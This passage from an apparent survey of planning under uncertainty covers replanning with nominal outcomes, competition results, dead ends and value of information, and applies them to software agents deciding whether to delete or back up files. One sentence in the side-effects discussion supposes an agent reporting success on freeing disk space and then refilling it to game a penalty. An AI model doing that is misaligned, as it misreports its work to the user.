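Let $F(x,\xi)$ be the total cost of making decision $x$ now if the uncertain quantities turn out to be $\xi$. The simplified planner picks one reference value $\bar\xi$ and finds the decision $\bar x$ that is cheapest for it. The value of the stochastic solution is then

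$$\text{VSS} = \mathbb{E}\big[F(\bar x,\xi)\big] - \min_x \mathbb{E}\big[F(x,\xi)\big]$$

The first term is the average cost of the simplified plan in the real, uncertain world, and the second is the lowest average cost that any decision can achieve, so the difference is never negative. $F$ already accounts for the best decisions the agent can make after seeing $\xi$, so the difference measures only the loss that those later decisions can't repair.

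The reference value is usually the average, but *Measuring the quality of 2SSP solutions*, a set of course notes, introduces the comparison for any single scenario. The choice of reference value can change which route the planner takes. With a 10% chance of a jam, the most likely surcharge on route A is 0. A planner that uses this value takes A, and the loss is 15 − 8 = 7. The average surcharge is 10, so a planner that uses the average compares 15 for A with 8 for B, takes B and loses nothing.

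Some replanners do use averages. GurobiPlan, described in *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan* (Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner, 2024), replaces an event with probability 0.1 by the number 0.1. That works for the van because the surcharge is added to the bill. It works less well when the cost depends on the uncertain quantity in a more complicated way.

Bricker, in *SLPwR*, gives a standard textbook example. A farmer has 500 acres for wheat, corn and sugar beets. Beets sell for $36 a ton up to 6,000 tons and $10 a ton beyond that. Yields are equally likely to be average, 20% lower or 20% higher. A farmer who plans for the average yield plants 300 acres of beets, which produce exactly 6,000 tons in an average year. In a good year they produce 7,200 tons, and the last 1,200 sell at the low price. In a bad year they produce only 4,800, and the missing 1,200 would have sold at the high price, so the gain in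 a good year doesn't make up for the loss in a bad one.

The best plan has 250 acres of beets, so that even a good harvest doesn't exceed 6,000 tons. It earns $108,390 on average, compared with $107,240 for the plan based on average yields. The difference, called the value of the stochastic solution, is $1,150, or about 1% of the profit. A perfect weather forecast would be worth another $7,016, about six times the gain from planning for uncertain weather.

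Planning for a range of outcomes can also bring almost no benefit. *Stochastic Distribution Network Reconfiguration under Load Uncertainty* (2026) compares two methods of choosing an electricity network's layout to reduce power losses, one using average demand and the other a range of demand scenarios. Both methods chose the same layout in seven of twelve cases. In the ten cases that the solver finished with both methods, power losses differed by at most 0.0017%.

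Problems with many stages need an extended version of the measure. *Modular and Mobile Capacity Planning for Hyperconnected Supply Chain Networks* (2026) uses one that fixes the capacity decisions of all earlier stages at their values in the average-based plan. An agent that replans after every step can change those decisions as it learns more, so this version may overstate the agent's loss.

### When planning on the average loses nothing

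In one important class of control problems, planning on the average is exactly optimal, however large the uncertainty. Engineers call this certainty equivalence. Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli (2014), in *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems*, give the standard result, which depends on four conditions:

- The next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input.
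- Independent random noise is added to it, and neither the state nor the control affects the size of the noise.
- The cost is quadratic, so it grows with the square of the distance from the target and of the control effort.
- There are no limits on the state or the control input.

A heater shows why this works. Let $y$ be the temperature that the controller aims for, measured in degrees from the target, and let $d$ be a random disturbance with an average of zero. If the cost is the square of the final error, the expected cost is

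$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y+d)^2\big] = y^2 + 2y\,\mathbb{E}[d] + \mathbb{E}[d^2] = y^2 + \mathbb{E}[d^2]$$

The noise adds a constant that the controller can't influence, so the best aim is $y = 0$, the same as without noise. If the disturbance is 2 degrees up or down with equal probability, aiming at the target costs 4 on average, while aiming one degree too high costs 5. Over many steps, the remaining cost stays quadratic at every stage, so the same argument applies.

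The result holds for the average disturbance, which may differ from the most likely one. Suppose the disturbance is −1 degree nine times out of ten and +9 degrees otherwise. The average is zero, but a planner that expects −1 aims one degree too high. Its average squared error is 10, compared with 9 for a planner that expects the average.

When the state or control is limited, the result is weaker. Chuang and colleagues show that planning on the average is then still optimal over a single step, but over longer periods they can guarantee this only in some regions of the state space. Near a limit, the remaining cost follows a different quadratic formula, and noise may move the system between the regions where the two formulas apply. In their model of a building with heated floors, however, planning on the average was optimal over the whole operating range.

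The approach can also work when the engineer has to estimate the system from data. According to *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019), a controller that treats the estimated model as the truth achieves a lower cost than earlier methods that allowed for errors in the model.

Lopsided losses violate the quadratic-cost condition, because a quadratic cost penalizes errors in both directions equally. Suppose the penalty is 10 for each degree below the target, because pipes may freeze, and 1 for each degree above it. The disturbance is again 2 degrees up or down. Aiming at the target now gives an average penalty of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 2 = 11. If the controller aims 2 degrees too high, the room is on target half the time and 4 degrees too warm the other half, for an average penalty of 2. The average disturbance is still zero, but planning on it now gives an average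 penalty 9 higher than aiming high does.

Flood protection has the same lopsided costs. *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (Toplu-Tutay, Hasenbein and colleagues, 2026) models how to protect 3,752 hospitals and nursing homes in Texas with measures such as floodwalls. If the water rises above a facility's wall, all its patients have to leave, and the repair bill grows with the excess depth. A wall that is one foot too high wastes only the cost of that foot. A hospital might have a one in ten chance of a four-foot flood and otherwise stay dry. The most likely depth is zero, so a planner who relied on it would build no wall. A one-foot wall would cover the average depth of 0.4 feet, but a four-foot flood would still force the hospital to evacuate.

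## How well do dead ends predict where replanning fails?

If replanning fails because of avoidable dead ends, FF-Replan should fail on problems that have them and succeed on the rest. We can check this against the published results of Yoon and colleagues, who ran both the most-likely-outcome and all-outcomes versions on the 2004 and 2006 competition problems, with thirty trials per problem.

### The 2004 problems

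The fourteen block-stacking and delivery problems had no dead ends, and the all-outcomes version reached the goal in every trial of all fourteen. The most-likely version did so on twelve and never on the other two, apparently because FF took too long to find plans. On the remaining six problems, the two versions succeeded this many times out of thirty:

| Problem | Dead ends | Most likely outcome | All outcomes |
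|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding blocks | Yes | 3 | 5 |
| Flat tires, no rescue | Yes | 7 | 7 |
| Towers of Hanoi | Yes | 0 | 11 |
| Filing | No | 14 | 29 |
| Flat tires, paid rescue | No | 30 | 30 |
| Air travel | No | 0 | 30 |

In exploding blocks, a block may explode when the arm puts it down, destroying whatever is underneath. The best method is to put the block down repeatedly on one that the goal doesn't need, and to build the tower only after it has exploded. In one version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the planner may move two disks at once, but doing so carries a higher risk of reaching a dead end.

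The all-outcomes results fit the prediction well, with at most 11 successes where there are dead ends and at least 29 where there are none. In the tire problem, the direct route has a 0.23 chance of success, or about 7 trips in 30, and both versions made exactly 7. mGPT, an entrant that searched the probabilistic model, made 16, close to the 17 expected from the best strategy. Yoon and colleagues also list an entrant with 30 successes, which is hard to explain if the best possible chance is 0.57.

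Dead ends can't explain two of the most-likely version's failures. In the air travel problem, boarding a plane rarely works on any one try, so this version finds no plan. In the filing problem, which involves sorting files into folders, this version's 14 successes took about 60 seconds each. That is about 14 of the 15 minutes allowed, so it probably ran out of time.

The perfect score on the tire problem with paid rescue is less impressive than it looks, because it measures how often the driver arrives but not the cost of getting there. By the figures in *Tireworld*, a driver who takes the direct route and pays for every rescue makes a loss on average.

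FF-Replan was the best planner on exploding blocks, a problem that should have suited it badly, and all nine other planners scored zero. Little and Thiebaux's test compares ignoring the probabilities with making the best use of them. In a competition, though, the rival planners have only fifteen minutes, and one that can't finish its calculations in that time gains nothing from knowing the probabilities.

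### The 2006 problems

The 2006 competition had nine domains (families of similar problems) with fifteen problems each. The table gives the percentage of successful trials. FF-Replan did not officially enter, so the last column shows the best of the four official entrants.

| Domain | Dead ends | Most likely outcome | All outcomes | Best official entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding blocks | Yes | 52 | 52 | 43 |
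| Drive | Yes | 0 | 71 | 56 |
| Pitchcatch | Yes | 0 | 54 | 23 |
| Schedule | Yes | 0 | 51 | 54 |
| Tireworld | Yes | 69 | 82 | 91 |
| Blocks | No | 77 | 86 | 100 |
| Elevators | No | 93 | 93 | 100 |
| Random | No | 73 | 100 | 65 |
| Air travel | No | 7 | 100 | 27 |

The all-outcomes version of FF-Replan averaged 95% in the domains without dead ends and 62% in those with them. FPG, the official winner, used reinforcement learning and averaged 58% and 50%. Dead ends therefore hurt FF-Replan much more than they hurt FPG. Even so, the all-outcomes version beat every official entrant on three of the five domains with dead ends and came second on the other two.

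Yoon and colleagues attribute this partly to speed. Their planner could handle large problems that slower planners could not, and two of the four official entrants never succeeded in Drive, Pitchcatch or Schedule. They also found that many of the dead ends hardly mattered. The exploding-blocks problems were much easier than in 2004 because a planner could mostly ignore explosions. In many tireworld problems, the driver didn't need to choose a route carefully. In the others, the planner seems to have avoided flats by luck. Its successful trips took only 2.7 actions on average.

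Knowing that a domain has dead ends therefore does little to predict whether replanning will fail on a particular problem in it. A dead end matters only if solving the problem requires a careful choice. Yoon and colleagues suggested that future organizers test their problems with a replanner while designing them, to make sure that it does badly on some.

The zeros in the most-likely column probably have another cause. In Schedule, for example, the planner has to process packets of certain types, some of which arrive very rarely. If it always assumes the most likely arrival, those packets never arrive in its predictions, so it can't find a plan.

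A newer comparison also gives a mixed result. Gimelfarb and colleagues tested GurobiPlan, the replanner that replaces chance events with their averages, against PROST on twelve domains from the 2011 and 2014 competitions. PROST, which won both competitions, simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the most promising actions. Scores run from 0, for doing no better than acting at random or doing nothing, to 1, for the best result of any planner tested. With five seconds per decision, PROST's three largest leads were all in domains with dead ends. It scored 0.99 to GurobiPlan's 0.36 in triangle tireworld, 0.96 to 0.37 in a navigation domain, and 1.00 to 0.61 in a traffic-crossing domain.

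But GurobiPlan won by 0.79 to 0.38 in a domain about choosing university courses, even though Gimelfarb and colleagues list that domain as having dead ends too. They suggest that it requires reasoning backward from the desired course through its prerequisites, which is hard for a planner that only searches forward. Finding any good plan was apparently harder in this domain than allowing for bad luck.

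### Failures with and without dead ends

Competition scores combine good decisions with fast planning. Hertle, Dornhege and colleagues (2014), in *An Experimental Comparison of Classical, FOND and Probabilistic Planning*, counted dead ends separately. They compared three planners:

- Fast Downward, a classical planner, which made a new plan after each surprise.
- MyND, a nondeterministic planner, which knows the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. It accepts a policy only if the goal stays within reach whatever happens.
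- PROST, which uses the probabilities.

Each had 100 runs on every problem in three domains. Rewards were negative, so a score closer to zero is better.

In the satellite domain, a camera has to photograph certain regions of the earth. It can shift north or south, but it moves one region east at every step, so after a failed photograph the satellite has to circle the earth before it can try again. Bad weather makes failure more likely. On the first of twenty problems, the replanner with most-likely outcomes averaged −151, compared with −66 for MyND and −62 for PROST. On the tenth, it averaged −2,203, compared with −885 for MyND and −677 for PROST. It matched or beat both of the other planners on only two problems.

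This domain has no dead ends, so they can't be the reason. In bad weather, the most likely result of taking a photograph is no picture, so in the replanner's model the photograph never succeeds. As long as one target has bad weather, the replanner can't find a complete plan. The air travel problem had the same fault. The all-outcomes version would have had a plan, but it ran out of memory, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the loss came from choosing the wrong nominal outcome and how much from ignoring the weather's effect on the odds.

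The second domain does have dead ends, but the most-likely version got stuck in none of its 1,000 runs, while the all-outcomes version got stuck in 534. A robot has to tidy several rooms, and it can't pick up anything that falls on the floor. It handles objects successfully with probability 0.9 if it looks at the table first and 0.3 if it doesn't. Failure is the most likely outcome of handling objects without looking, so the most-likely version never plans to do it, whereas the all-outcomes version could assume success. If handling them without looking worked 51% of the time, the most-likely version would assume success too.

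PROST never got stuck in this domain either, but from the fifth problem on it did nothing useful. A planner can avoid every dead end by not attempting the task, so an evaluation should measure progress as well as count dead ends.

### How to count the runs that got stuck

The third domain was triangle tireworld, with a 0.2 chance of a flat on each move. Both versions of the replanner took the short route and got stuck equally often:

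| Problem | Replanner: runs stuck out of 100 | PROST: runs stuck out of 100 | Replanner: average reward | PROST: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| 4 | 79 | 0 | −8 | −21 |
| 7 | 95 | 0 | −14 | −36 |
| 10 | 98 | 20 | −20 | −52 |

The figure for the fourth problem matches seven stops without spares, since 1 − 0.8⁷ is 0.79. As predicted, replanning fails almost completely on large maps. Yet the replanner has the higher average reward in every row.

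This is because Hertle and colleagues averaged rewards only over runs that didn't reach a dead end. On the tenth problem, the replanner's −20 is the average of the two runs that got through. If each stuck run counted as −100, the replanner would average about −98 and PROST about −62. MyND never got stuck on the problems it solved, but it found no policy for the eighth problem or any larger one.

Hertle and colleagues did give their replanners some information about probabilities. An outcome with probability $p$ cost $1/p$ in the determinized problem, which is the average number of attempts needed if a failure changes nothing:

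$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} i\,p\,(1-p)^{i-1} = \frac{1}{p}$$

For boarding a plane with a 1/20 chance per try, this formula gives the correct cost of 20 attempts. But it is correct only if the agent can try again, which it can't do after reaching a dead end. For the climber on the roof, the formula gives a cost of 1/0.6 = 1.67 for climbing down alone and 2 for getting help, so the climber would choose to climb down alone. In triangle tireworld, a move without a flat has a cost of 1/0.8 = 1.25 on either route, so the shorter route still gets the lower total.

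### How many surprises does a plan have to allow for?

The dead-end test gives a yes-or-no answer, and it misses losses like those on the racetrack, where the car always finishes. Pineda and Zilberstein's reduced models suggest a graded test that covers both kinds of failure. In these models, each action has at most $l$ primary outcomes, and a plan allows for at most $k$ exceptions to them in one run.

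To keep count, the model adds a number $j$ to each state $s$, for the exceptions that the plan still allows. It starts at $k$. If $P_a$ is the set of states that the primary outcomes of action $a$ lead to, the new transition probabilities are

$$T'\big((s',j')\mid(s,j),a\big)=\begin{cases}T(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } j>0,\ s'\in P_a,\ j'=j\\[2pt] T(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } j>0,\ s'\notin P_a,\ j'=j-1\\[2pt] \dfrac{T(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_{u\in P_a}T(u\mid s,a)} & \text{if } j=j'=0,\ s'\in P_a\end{cases}$$

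and zero in all other cases. While $j$ is above zero, the planner uses the real probabilities, and each exception lowers $j$ by one. Once $j$ reaches zero, the planner assumes that only primary outcomes can happen and scales up their probabilities to add up to 1.

The graded test is to start at $k=0$, as FF-Replan with most-likely outcomes does, and raise $k$, the number of surprises a plan allows for, until the plans stop improving. If they are already as good as possible at $k=0$, the agent can plan on the most likely outcomes. The higher the $k$ it needs, the more surprises it has to plan for. The climber needs $k=1$, to allow for a fall. A driver without a spare tire also needs $k=1$, to allow for a flat, but a driver with one spare needs $k=2$, because only the second flat leaves the car stranded.

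On the racetrack, most of the benefit came from the first surprise. The table gives ranges over three finish lines, with one primary outcome per action:

| Exceptions allowed for ($k$) | Extra moves compared with the optimal policy | Planning time compared with the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19–35% | less than 0.1% |
| 1 | 2–4% | 0.3–2% |
| 2 | 1–1.5% | 7–25% |
| 3 | 0.4–0.8% | 48–119% |

Whether to stop at one or two depends on how much the last few percent matter. At $k=3$, planning for one of the finish lines took longer than solving the full problem.

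Raising $l$ helped less consistently. When the planner also treated one kind of slip as a normal outcome, still with $k=0$, the car needed fewer moves to reach two of the finish lines but slightly more to reach the third. On three other tracks, the best choice of two primary outcomes per action reduced the extra cost from 9%, 28% and 49% to 5%, 7% and 12%.

Planners needed more foresight in exploding blocks. Pineda and Zilberstein gave each planner 50 attempts at each of ten problems from the 2008 competition. FF-Replan succeeded in 187 of the 500 attempts with most-likely outcomes and in 200 with all outcomes. Their own planner, which plans for up to $k$ exceptions and calls FF once those are used up, succeeded in 214 attempts with $k=1$ and 252 with $k=3$. They tried no value above 3, so a higher one might have done better.

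The result also depends on which outcomes the planner treats as nominal. In triangle tireworld, a planner with $k=0$ that assumed a flat on every move succeeded in all 50 attempts on each of the first nine problems. On the tenth, it succeeded 28 times before running out of time. A planner that assumed no flats succeeded 30, 10 and 4 times on the first three problems and never after that. A high $k$ may therefore reflect badly chosen nominal outcomes rather than a need for probabilistic planning.

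Pineda and Zilberstein note that one can construct cases in which raising $k$, and so allowing for more exceptions, makes the plan worse. Computing the exact value of a reduced model with $k$ above zero takes more work than solving the original problem, so the test is practical mainly on small versions of a task.

### Parking, elevators and slow planners

Some researchers now use Little and Thiebaux's idea to justify replanning. *Efficient Parking Search using Shared Fleet Data* (Strauß, Rottkamp and colleagues, 2024) describes the search for a parking space as often "probabilistically uninteresting". Its simulated drivers in Melbourne can see which spaces are free, but another car may take a space before they arrive. The replanner assumes that every space stays as it is. This assumption is usually right, because driving to the next intersection takes little time compared with how long a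 space usually stays free or occupied. If it is wrong, the driver finds out early and loses little.

They compared replanning with hindsight planning, which samples 100 possible futures, finds the best plan for each as if the driver knew it in advance, and averages the costs. The table gives the average number of seconds that parking added to a trip:

| Destinations | Availability of spaces | Replanning | Hindsight planning |
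|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out, based on real demand | Real sensor data | 41 | 122 |
| Spread out, based on real demand | Simulated shortage | 104 | 95 |
| 20 cars to one address | Real sensor data | 667 | 515 |
| 20 cars to one address | Simulated shortage | 954 | 476 |

Replanning was much better under realistic conditions and took about 0.1 seconds of computing per trip rather than 10. It was the worse method when many drivers competed for the same few spaces. No driver hit a dead end in the usual sense, although Strauß and colleagues counted a search that never succeeded as a two-hour trip. Hertle and colleagues would have left such a run out of the average.

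When the 20 cars shared which space each was heading for, the times with real sensor data fell to 106 seconds for replanning and 109 for hindsight planning. Most of the replanner's loss had come from not knowing where the other cars were going, and predicting random arrivals and departures had been a poor substitute for knowing.

Wrong guesses waste more actions in one of the tests by Conway and colleagues. A robot looks for a package, its recipient and a staff member in a two-floor building, where each elevator ride takes ten actions. With FF-Replan, the robot first goes where the item is most likely to be. If the item isn't there and the next most likely place is on the floor the robot just left, it rides straight back. POrTAL, the planner that samples many possible locations, needed fewer steps in every version of this test. Conway and colleagues designed the test in the spirit of triangle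 tireworld, although every elevator ride is reversible.

*Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (2026) proves that a robot that replans as it searches for a missing object is sure to finish if the object stays where it is, the robot's sensors make no errors, and each new plan either determines where the object is or checks places that account for some minimum share of the original probability. The paper also warns that outside such searches, an optimistic planner can get stuck without ever finding a valid plan.

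Replanning can also fail before the agent has moved. In a changing environment, a plan may expire while the planner is still working on it. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) found that this happened in 0.6%, 10.8% and 11.1% of cases on three maps, even though planning took only milliseconds. The agent then has to start planning again at once and may never leave its starting point, even if the most likely outcome is safe.

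### Improved determinization

Several later planners keep the fast classical planner and add some information about risk. Yoon and colleagues themselves tried one of the simplest fixes. Before acting, their program simulates each available action many times, using FF-Replan to finish the task in each simulation, and picks the action with the best average result. In the climber's case, 40% of the simulated climbs would end in a fall, so the average for climbing would reflect the danger. An early version clearly improved on FF-Replan in the exploding-blocks problems from 2006.

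RFF, which won the 2008 competition, plans for possible surprises until the chance of meeting one it has no plan for falls below a set limit. In Pineda and Zilberstein's test on exploding blocks, it succeeded in 187 attempts, the same number as FF-Replan with most-likely outcomes. Planning a response to an explosion helps little if the explosion has made the goal unreachable. To avoid the explosion, a planner has to compare the risks before the arm puts the block down. SSiPP, which solves the full probabilistic problem but looks only a few steps ahead, succeeded 250 times.

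Determinization is also still useful for helping planners that do use the probabilities. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) uses the all-outcomes version of a problem to find landmarks, which are conditions that every successful run must meet at some point. This is safe because every real path to the goal also exists in the simplified problem. The landmarks then guide a search that samples outcomes with their actual probabilities.

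Schmalz points out in *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees* that even the best current replanners can't guarantee that their solutions are optimal or certain to reach the goal. Schmalz's planner, CoGNeRe, uses methods from operations research to add such guarantees, while still finding a first solution quickly and improving it over time.

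## How can the test be applied to a software agent's environment?

Little and Thiebaux wrote their test for problems in which a modeler has listed every state, action and probability. Nobody has such a list for an office's file server or a person's mailbox, but the test still translates into questions that someone could answer about either:

1. Is there more than one way to do the task?
2. Does the choice change the chance of a loss?
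3. Can anyone undo the loss, who can do it, and for how long?
4. What does the safer way cost?

Using the test this way is an analysis rather than an established result. The planning experiments used formal models with known probabilities, so they don't show how well these questions would classify real software tasks.

Suppose someone asks an agent to free 20 gigabytes on a shared disk. The agent can delete a folder that looks abandoned, or move it to a cheaper disk for a few months. Deleting is more likely to destroy something that a colleague needs, so the choice affects the risk. If the administrator keeps nightly copies for 30 days, a colleague can get a deleted file back by asking within that time, but not later. Moving the folder takes longer, and the second disk costs money.

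As with the delivery van, a safer way that costs $g$ more and lowers the chance of a loss by $\Delta p$ is worth taking when

$$\Delta p \cdot L > g$$

where $L$ is the average loss that remains after any attempt at recovery. A cheap and reliable recovery makes $L$ small, so the agent can often plan on the nominal outcome. The first question nearly always gets a yes, because an agent can usually stop and ask.

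### Uncertainty about what is already true

Most software commands are deterministic, unlike the robot arm's random drops of its block. Given the same files and permissions, a command to delete a folder does the same thing every time. The uncertainty comes from what the agent hasn't seen. It may not know whether a server name points to a test machine or the live one, or whether a folder holds old drafts or the only copy of the accounts. Such facts are hidden state, like the location of the cup that the robot had to bring to the kitchen.

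*Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* (Bonet, 2009) studies a formal version of this situation. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which the agent can't see the whole state. In Bonet's version, every action and every observation has one fixed result, so the only uncertainty is about the starting state. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) shows that any POMDP has an equivalent of this kind for any finite number of turns, which no agent could tell from the original by anything it did or observed.

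Little and Thiebaux's condition therefore still applies if the probabilities describe what the agent believes. Suppose the agent gives a folder a 98% chance of being junk and a 2% chance of holding live data, and losing live data would make the task a failure. Call this belief $b$. If a check would reveal the truth and the agent could free the space some other way, then

$$0 < P^*(b,\text{delete}) = 0.98 < P^*(b,\text{check first}) = 1$$

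Deleting live data is therefore a non-trivially avoidable dead end.

When part of the state is hidden, retrying a failed action makes sense only if something may have changed since the last attempt. Planning researchers often assume fairness, meaning that an action repeated often enough will eventually produce each of its possible outcomes. But a command that fails because the agent lacks permission will fail again. In Bonet's model, a policy that returns to an earlier belief state is stuck in a loop and has infinite cost. A request that timed out on a busy network may be worth retrying, because the network may since have recovered.

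Agents built on language models differ in how much they assume about hidden state. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared two strategies in simulated buildings and households. An aggressive agent guessed every missing fact and planned all the way to the goal, replanning when the environment rejected an action. A conservative agent planned only as far as its observations allowed. Both solved about the same share of tasks. In a search for a coin among nine rooms, the aggressive agents made far more failed attempts, but when they had accurate statistics on how the rooms were connected, they needed about 40% fewer calls to the model.

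The models treated those statistics almost as facts, so in effect they planned on the most likely layout, as a nominal-outcome planner would. A wrong guess did little harm here, because the simulator rejected the impossible move and the agent tried another. But a file system doesn't reject a command to delete the wrong folder. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend the aggressive strategy for familiar settings with low stakes and the conservative one where the stakes are high.

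### What a check is worth

A nominal-outcome planner assigns no value to checking because it plans as if the folder is junk. In its model, "delete" reaches the goal in one step, while "check, then delete" takes two.

Suppose that deleting live data costs 3,000 minutes of work to recreate it, and looking inside the folder first costs one minute. With a 2% chance of live data, deleting at once loses 0.02 × 3,000 = 60 minutes on average. The check saves those 60 minutes for the price of one. It breaks even when

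$$p = \frac{1}{3{,}000} \approx 0.03\%$$

so it pays off even if only one such folder in 2,000 holds anything important.

This assumes a perfect check. A check that misses half of the live folders saves 30 minutes on average, and its break-even risk doubles to about 0.07%. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the junk folders, and each false alarm takes someone 20 minutes, that adds about one minute on average. The check is still well worth making at a 2% risk, but no longer at 0.03%.

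*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) proves that planners of this type, including FF-Replan, can perform badly. Its example is a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 100 points, opening the other earns none, and listening loses 1 point but reveals where the tiger is. An agent that knew the tiger's location would have no reason to listen, so a planner that plans as if nothing were uncertain never listens either. It picks a door and earns 50 points on average, while an agent that listens first earns 99.

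The expected value of information is the average value of the agent's position after an observation minus its value before. In the puzzle it is 100 − 50 = 50. Arora and colleagues show that it is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. It is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever it found, so looking inside a folder it will delete anyway wastes time.

Planners that represent uncertainty can still gather too little information. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) examines planners that simulate many possible futures and run more simulations of actions that look promising. Gathering information delays the reward, so it looks unpromising at first, and the planner may stop simulating it before finding the particular sequence of later actions that makes it worthwhile.

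One remedy is to plan over beliefs. *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* (Garrett, Paxton and colleagues, 2019) describes a kitchen robot whose plans include actions such as opening a drawer to see what is inside. The robot updates its probabilities for where things are after each observation. Some related planners also set conditions on beliefs, such as requiring that the robot know an object's position to a given accuracy with a given probability.

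A similar condition would help the agent with the folder. If a rule forbids deletion unless the chance of live data is below 0.03%, the planner can't reach its goal without checking the folder first. It can then assume that the check will find junk, and replan if it finds accounts, because nothing has been deleted yet. Garrett and colleagues warn that assuming the most likely observation still fails when success depends on a less likely one. For example, if a search of any single folder will probably turn up nothing, a planner that assumes this result will never expect to find the file it needs.

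### Whose goal counts?

Whether a state is a dead end depends on whose goal it rules out. Suppose a user tells an agent to free disk space, and the largest folder holds the only copy of the user's photographs. Deleting the folder is certain to achieve the agent's goal. In the agent's model, this is as good as deleting temporary files, and neither choice leads to a dead end. But the user wanted to free space and keep the photographs, so deleting them leads to a dead end for the user's goal.

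The photographs were lost because the stated goal didn't include keeping them, and better probabilities wouldn't have saved them. If the goal had included keeping them, $P^*$ for deleting them would have been zero, and any planner would have avoided deleting them, as it avoids jumping off the cliff path. Probabilities do matter when the agent isn't sure whether other copies exist. If there is a 0.9 probability that the user's phone has copies, deleting the photographs has a 0.9 chance of satisfying the user, while deleting temporary files is certain to. An agent that plans on the most likely case would assume the phone has copies.

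*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turns the same mismatch into a test. An agent has to get past a box to reach its destination. The shorter path makes it push the box somewhere it can never be moved back from, while the longer path lets it return the box afterwards. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the destination, so the permanent damage doesn't lower its reward. Penalizing every departure from what would have happened without the agent can backfire, because the agent may restore the original situation once it has finished. On the full disk, it could report success and then fill the space again.

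*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes an extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks later. An agent that deleted the photographs would then lose some of that reward if a later task might be to make an album from them. The result depends on which future tasks the designer includes, and the paper suggests learning them from human feedback. *Be Considerate* (2021) objects to measuring only the agent's own future abilities and adds the welfare and agency of others. Deleting a colleague's files may not reduce the abilities of an agent that will never need them, but it does reduce the colleague's.

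In the questions above, "loss" therefore has to mean a loss to anyone whose interests the user would want the agent to respect, including people who never gave the agent instructions.

### From an exact undo to a permanent loss

The size of $L$ depends mostly on recovery. Software effects fall roughly into four levels:

| Level | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undone exactly | An action that reverses the first one | Clearing a checkbox on an unsent form |
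| Restored from a copy | A full record of the earlier state, and permission to put it back | Overwriting a file that has a backup |
| Compensated | A further action that leaves an acceptable result, at a price | Canceling a booking for a fee |
| Permanent | Nothing is enough | Deleting unique data, or revealing a secret |

Several recent papers use similar scales. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) traces its scale to sagas, a database technique in which each step of a long transaction has a compensating step. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which covers agents that operate graphical interfaces, separates reversible, compensatable and irreversible actions. Its rollback screen marks the effects the system can't take back, so that users don't mistake a partial undo for a complete one. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) puts exact undo and restoration in one class and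 adds another for recovery that needs a person or an outside process.

The scales classify some actions differently. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count intended delivery to an outsider as irreversible, because deleting the message doesn't remove what the reader has learned.

Planning research gives a more exact account of the top two levels. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining ActionReversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action $a$ uniformly reversible over a set of states if one fixed sequence of actions $\pi$ undoes it from all of them:

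$$\pi(a(s)) = s \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ in the set where } a \text{ is possible}$$

Moving a file from one folder to another is reversible in this sense, because moving it back always works. Overwriting a file is not, because it produces the same state whatever the file contained, so no fixed sequence of actions can always restore the earlier version. But overwriting becomes reversible if the set contains only states in which an up-to-date copy exists, so a backup changes the action's level.

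Reversible actions are safe to try, and some irreversible ones are safe too. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) tested 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. In the climber problem and triangle tireworld, every action was irreversible, including those on the safe route. A user may want a permanent change, so an agent that refused every irreversible action would often be useless.

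Canonaco and colleagues also ask how much an undo costs. In their example, a shopping agent can undo adding an item to the cart in one step, but placing the order is harder to reverse. If the item has shipped, returning it costs 10, and finding it again and putting it back in the cart costs another 2. The item may also become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit. The agent is sure to succeed eventually only under the fairness assumption, which may not hold if the item is discontinued.

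Of the 1,871 actions, 383 had an undo with a guaranteed maximum cost and 506 had an undo guaranteed only under fairness. Another 158 were irreversible, and the tests left 813 undecided. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should consider asking a person before any action without an acceptable maximum undo cost. Their models contain no probabilities, so they can't be used to calculate the average cost of an undo.

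An average shows why an unreliable backup is worth less than it seems. Take the folder again, and suppose that restoring it from a backup takes 30 minutes and works 95% of the time. A wrong deletion now costs

$$L = 30 + 0.05 \times 3{,}000 = 180 \text{ minutes}$$

instead of 3,000. The one-minute check breaks even at a risk of about 0.6% rather than 0.03%, so it is still worth making at 2%. Most of the remaining loss, 150 minutes out of 180, comes from the one restoration in twenty that fails.

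Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for an exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring a copy can destroy later work. In their tests, an agent edited a text file and another writer then changed it. Restoring the whole saved file erased the second writer's work in all eight trials. Merging the versions preserved that work in the four trials where the edits were in different paragraphs. Where both edits changed the same line, the merging program left the file unchanged.

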